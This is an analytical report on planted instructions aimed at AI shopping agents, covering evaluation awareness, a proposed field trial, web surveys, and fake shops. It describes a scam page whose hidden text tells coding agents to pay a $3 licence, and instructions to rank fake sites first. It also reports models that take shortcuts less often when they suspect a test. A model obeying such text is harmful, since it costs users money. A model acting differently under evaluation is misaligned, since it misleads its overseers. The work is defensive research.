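A model may behave differently if it suspects that a shop is fake. A simple mock website selling four identical-looking pencils gives it some reason to suspect this, and so does a crude instruction in the middle of a restaurant's description.

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on how well monitors, often other AI models, can catch a misbehaving agent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The institute did not test shopping, so the figure may be very different in a simulated shop.

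A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic used a stricter measure, counting the transcripts in which the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice. The share was 43% in Mythos 5.2's behavioural audits, up from 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

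peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation measured had a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

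How a simulated shop affects the measured rate of obedience probably depends on what the model infers about the test's purpose. If it treats the shop as a security test, it may refuse an instruction that it would follow in a real shop, and the measured rate will be too low. If it treats completing purchases as the goal, it may follow a seller's instruction to pay that it would refuse in a real shop, and the rate will be too high.

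A rough calculation shows how large the first error could be. Suppose suspicion affects a share $a$ of test runs and always prevents obedience in those runs, while in the others the agent obeys as often as it would in real use. Then

$$p_{\text{use}} = \frac{p_{\text{test}}}{1-a}.$$

A measured rate of 2% would mean a real rate of 3.5% if $a$ is 43%, and 50% if $a$ is 96%. The 50% figure is very unlikely, because models often consider that they might be in a test without changing what they do. But a low rate is less reassuring from a highly suspicious model than from one that rarely thinks about tests. If suspicion grows with each release, it could make newer models look more resistant than they are.

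Researchers could measure how much a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behavior by running the same shopping test with three versions of the user's request. They could leave out any mention of a test in the first, describe it as a test of resistance to sellers' orders in the second, and describe it as a test of completed purchases in the third. If the model obeyed sellers about equally often in all three, suspicion would be a minor problem for that model.

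Suspicion of a test matters more here than the institute's other findings about monitoring. An agent fooled by a seller usually has nothing to hide and so no reason to evade its monitor, and its reasoning may show exactly why it picked the jacket.

### A field trial with real shoppers

Researchers would have to test agents on real purchases to find out how often agents in use obey sellers' planted instructions. They could recruit people who already shop with Muse, ChatGPT or another agent, and ask a large marketplace to take part. The shoppers would buy things they wanted. They would agree beforehand that some listings might contain test instructions, but they wouldn't know which ones.

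On each visit, the marketplace would pick a suitable listing at random and show the agent one of four versions.

| Version of the listing | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | How often the agent chooses the product anyway |
| With a neutral sentence | The effect of extra text |
| With a plain planted order to choose the product | Obedience to a crude order |
| With an order that attackers have revised against the same agent | Obedience to a well-crafted order |

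The promoted product would have to be about as good and as cheap as its rivals, and returns would be free, so that nobody lost money. The researchers would record whether the agent read the listing, what it put in the cart, whether the user approved the purchase, and whether they later returned it. Comparing carts with completed purchases would show how much protection the approval step gives. If the revised order put the product in 10% more carts but led to only 1% more purchases, users would have prevented most of the extra purchases.

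A second part of the trial would let some test sellers rewrite their planted instructions every week, using only their own sales figures. Any improvement in how well the instructions worked between the first week and the eighth would show how much the fixed tests miss. The trial could also repeat the earlier comparison of polite questions and orders about a private spending limit.

The trial would have to be large. If agents choose the unchanged listing 5% of the time, the trial would need about 8,100 visits for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%. A university could probably manage that with a willing marketplace. Detecting a rise to 5.2%, the 0.2-point excess from the earlier example, would take about 190,000 visits for each version.

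Only a big marketplace or an agent's developer has that much traffic. Developers already monitor some of what their models do after release, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring in deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. But a developer's logs can provide the control condition only if a marketplace varies the listings at random. The two would have to run the trial together, and ideally they would let outside researchers publish each agent's rate, even if it was embarrassing.

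## Whether real sellers plant instructions

The danger to shoppers depends on how often their agents encounter planted instructions and how often the agents obey them. Researchers have found planted instructions on thousands of live web pages. Most are jokes, protests against data collection or traps for bots, and only about a tenth promote something. Fraudsters have also tried to make agents pay them, but the security company that found the clearest example has no evidence that any agent outside its own tests paid.

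### Hidden text that asks for a payment

Zscaler uncovered the payment scam that Mascellino described, and its report lists eleven websites. Ten belong to one campaign, which advertises fake software tools through ten projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The eleventh impersonates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings.

One of the ten sites is made to look like the documentation for a Python library, a package of reusable code. The scammers filled the page with search terms so that a coding agent looking for the library would find the page. In text positioned off the screen, they tell the agent that it must buy a \$3 developer licence to fix an error. They repeat the demand in the page's structured data, a machine-readable summary for search engines. The agent can pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the scammers' wallet.

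The target here is a programmer's agent, not a shopper's. But other projects in the campaign pose as tools for tracking sneaker releases and booking restaurant tables, so the same people may also be targeting agents that run errands.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models without real money. Four of the models (15%) paid: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler doesn't report how often each model paid over repeated runs, so this isn't a 15% obedience rate. The test also had no control condition, and the visible page offers human visitors the same payment options, so some agents might have paid without the hidden text.

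Zscaler tested models on a fake DeBank site that contains a hidden instruction to rank it first. GPT-5.4 called the site legitimate when it saw the page alongside other sources that didn't include the real DeBank site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it saw only the fake page. When Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, no model called the fake one legitimate. If the same is true of shopping agents, an agent that obeys an instruction to skip comparisons may also become easier to deceive.

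The scammers' wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the amount the page requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. Card payments wouldn't appear in the wallet, so an agent could still have paid by card. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, mentions financial losses, but Zscaler documents none.

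Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the scammers may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. A \$150 limit would let a \$3 charge through, but a list of permitted payees would block it.

### What surveys of the web have found

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of planted instructions. The addresses came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Removing tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches left 9,676 pages, or about one in every 124,000 addresses. They found about 2,000 more pages through two search services for internet-connected machines. The table covers all three sources.

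| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Pages | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Expose bots | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
| Promote something or improve its reputation | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 | 10 |

The rows overlap because one instruction can have several purposes. Much of the first row looks like pranks or protest. One page, for example, contains an instruction to write "cabbage" five million times.

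Instructions from ordinary merchants are most likely to be in the fifth row, which makes up about 10% of the total. This row includes 1,040 instructions that promote content or products, but they come from only 35 sites. Another 502, on 85 sites, demand positive reviews, in one case for an Excel tutorial. One site has instructions on 540 of its pages telling AI systems to treat it as the authoritative source. Counting pages therefore makes the practice look more common among businesses than it is.

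None of the categories covers instructions to pay or to reveal a budget. The few attempts at theft targeted things like passwords for software services and the system's own instructions.

Khodayari and colleagues found elevated rates on shopping sites, including some popular ones, but they don't say how many of those pages were product listings. In the Common Crawl data, 2,058 affected pages contained text that outsiders had posted to the site, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. So they found at most 2,058 pages with affected marketplace listings, and job advertisements may account for many of those pages.

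The survey probably missed the instructions that would work best in a shop. It searched for familiar phrases, mostly in English, whereas a clever seller would make an instruction sound like ordinary shopping advice. It also couldn't detect text in images, pages behind a login, or instructions that a site shows only to AI agents. But about two-thirds of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already had planted text then, which suggests that many owners add such text once and leave it, instead of testing and revising it as a determined seller would.

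*AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search by Google researchers, who checked the matches with Gemini and then with human reviewers. They also found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, and businesses trying to get AI assistants to recommend them over rivals. One of the promotional texts seemed to come from an automated tool for improving search rankings. If such tools become common, a shop could plant instructions that its owner didn't write and perhaps doesn't even know about.

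Google reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The malicious examples involve stealing data and deleting files, so the increase doesn't show that more sellers were planting instructions.

*Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team at another security company, Palo Alto Networks, lists unauthorised transactions among the aims of instructions planted on malicious sites. One page sells "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contains hidden text instructing an AI system that checks advertisements to approve the page. The seller is targeting human shoppers, and thousands of them could be exposed to the scam if the page gets past a single checker. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a checker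 in use.

Unit 42 concludes that attackers are already using planted instructions as a weapon, while Google describes most attempts as unsophisticated. The difference may come partly from their sources, because Unit 42 used internet activity data that its company collects automatically and Google used a public archive. Unit 42's article opens with a directive telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes, and someone counting carelessly would include that directive as a planted instruction.

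Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes the open web as slowly filling with traps for agents. The trend may be real, but the traps are still very rare, at one page in 124,000, and most of the pages that contain them don't sell anything.

### Fake shops need no instructions

A fraudster can cheat a shopper without planting instructions for the agent. If a user asks for a cheap pair of Birkenstocks, a convincing copy of the brand's shop only has to appear in the search results. The agent is already trying to buy the shoes, so training it to ignore sellers' instructions won't help.

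Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, tested how often chatbots show people risky shops. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. The rate fell from 12% in the first round of questions to 7% in the second.

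Press accounts of these chatbots differ. Geekweek Interia's *AI poleca fałszywe sklepy. Klienci nie wiedzą, że są oszukiwani* (2026) gives a rate of 18% for the same three. That figure may come from another test, since Podqi's overall rate can't be higher than 15%, the rate for the worst of the three.

A second discrepancy concerns how often ChatGPT gave warnings. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, writes that it did so in 24% of its responses. Antipov makes clear that the 24% applies only to answers containing a risky site, so ChatGPT gave warnings in about 2% of all its answers.

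Across the three chatbots, 57% of answers that included a risky site recommended it, 34% listed it without a warning, and 9% advised against it. This works out to about 5% of all answers recommending a risky site. In one of these, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official Stüssy shop and guaranteed that its goods were genuine.

Podqi's broad definition of risk includes suspected sellers of counterfeits and abandoned web addresses that a scammer might take over later, so some of the sites couldn't yet cheat anyone. Podqi also wrote the questions, and those about regional shops and international delivery produced risky sites 16% of the time. Real shoppers may ask such questions less often than Podqi did. The study measured what chatbots told people, not how many people or agents then bought something.

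Even so, fake shops look much more common than planted instructions. If a chatbot read ten random web pages for each answer, it would encounter a planted instruction of any kind in about one in 12,000 answers, based on Khodayari and colleagues' rate. Podqi found a risky site in about one in 11 answers. Chatbots don't read pages at random, so the true gap could be much smaller, but it would have to shrink about a thousandfold to disappear.

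CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that AI has also made fake shops cheaper to build. A fake company may not need a polished site to be recommended. ConsumerAffairs describes a test in which researchers put an invented company among five real ones in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended it in at least 94% of runs. Only Claude Fable 5 consistently noticed that it couldn't verify the company and left it out.

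### What a seller stands to gain and lose

The main cost of planting an order is the risk of getting caught, and human customers will rarely notice one, since about 87% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible on the page. If an order brings in an expected gain of $G$ a month, and getting caught would cost the seller $L$, planting it pays only if the chance $d$ of getting caught that month satisfies

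$$d < \frac{G}{L}.$$

In the earlier example, a listing that 50,000 agents open each month gained \$2,000 a month from an excess obedience of 0.2 percentage points. Suppose the shop also earns \$20,000 a month from honest sales, and the marketplace would ban it for a year if it found the planted instruction. The ban would cost the shop \$240,000, so planting the instruction is profitable only if the monthly chance of getting caught is below about 0.8%. If the excess were 20 points, the monthly gain would be \$200,000, and planting the instruction would be profitable at any chance below about 83%.

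A fraudster who can replace a lost website for \$100 has little reason to stop in either case. Better models should therefore discourage established shops well before they discourage fraudsters.

Established shops also have safer ways to influence agents. In StakeBench, reviews that only praised a product worked almost as well as those claiming authority, and in *Magentic Marketplace* the first seller to answer usually won the sale. A shop that can gain sales through favourable descriptions and fast replies may see no reason to risk a ban.

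Site owners used a similar trick on search engines 25 years ago, putting white text on a white background to improve their rankings (Walsh, 2026, *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*). Google's web-search spam policies, which Khodayari and colleagues cite, now have a section on hidden text and links. An established shop that broke these policies would risk losing human visitors as well as agents.

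AI companies can also remove sellers from the results their agents see. TechSpot reports that OpenAI removed cloned shops from its search index after people found them in ChatGPT's answers. Removal hurts an established shop much more than a scammer who can register another web address.

Consumer law is less clear. CUHK Business School notes that regulators in the US and the UK have banned fake reviews, but distinguishes these from content written to influence AI systems without misleading consumers. Under that distinction, a seller who invents a review to sway an agent would risk breaking the bans, because the review is false whoever reads it. A hidden instruction attached to an honest description is harder to classify. It contains no false claim, but the shopper never sees it and may get a worse deal because of it. Regulators could clarify this by stating whether misleading a person's agent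 counts as misleading the person.

### How frequency changes the risk

Nobody has published the share of product listings that contain planted instructions, so the inputs below are invented. As in the earlier calculation for a single shopper, suppose that one listing in 1,000 contains a planted instruction, that these listings are spread at random, and that an agent reads 20 listings per purchase. Agents would then read at least one planted instruction in about 2% of purchases, or about 19,800 in a million. If they obeyed in 1% of those purchases, there would be about 200 cases, and if they obeyed in 50%, about 9,900. The table shows how these results change when planted instructions are more or less common.

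| Listings with an order (invented) | Exposed purchases per million | Obeyed at 1% | Obeyed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 182,000 | 1,800 | 91,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19,800 | 200 | 9,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 2 | 100 |

An agent that obeys 1% of planted instructions in the worst of these markets would follow 18 times as many as an agent that obeys half of them in the cleanest. A shopper whose agent rarely obeys planted instructions could therefore be worse off than one whose agent often does, if the first shopper used a marketplace that didn't check its listings.

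The rate at which sellers plant instructions and the rate at which agents obey them probably also affect each other. Sellers have less reason to plant instructions that agents ignore, and may stop. If halving the obedience rate also halved the number of planted instructions, the number obeyed would fall by about three-quarters. Current surveys may show few planted instructions partly because shopping agents were still rare when the researchers collected their pages.

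Planted instructions may also cluster among a few sellers. If one seller in 1,000 planted an instruction in every listing, and an agent read 20 listings from a single seller, 1,000 purchases in a million would be exposed, compared with 19,800 if each listing came from a different seller. The promotional instructions on the web do cluster, with about 1,000 pages on 35 sites. But an agent that compares many sellers to find better prices would be more likely to read a planted instruction.

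### Counts that would replace the invented inputs

A large marketplace could measure the share of listings with planted instructions by sampling listings in proportion to how often agents open them. Reviewers would need to judge what each text asks an agent to do, because a search for familiar phrases would miss instructions written as shopping advice. For independent shops, researchers should load each page twice, once as an ordinary browser and once as a known shopping agent, to catch instructions shown only to agents. If a random sample of 3,000 listings contained no planted instructions, the true share would probably be below one in 1,000. Ruling out a share as high as one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 listings.

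Agent developers can already use their logs to count how many listings an agent reads per purchase and how many different sellers wrote them. The field trial with real shoppers would measure how often agents obey planted instructions. Payment companies could check whether agents made any of the \$3 card payments that Zscaler's scammers asked for, which the wallet's records can't show. The marketplace would have to repeat its count every few months, since sellers who had no reason to plant instructions in 2025 may have one now that agents are buying things.
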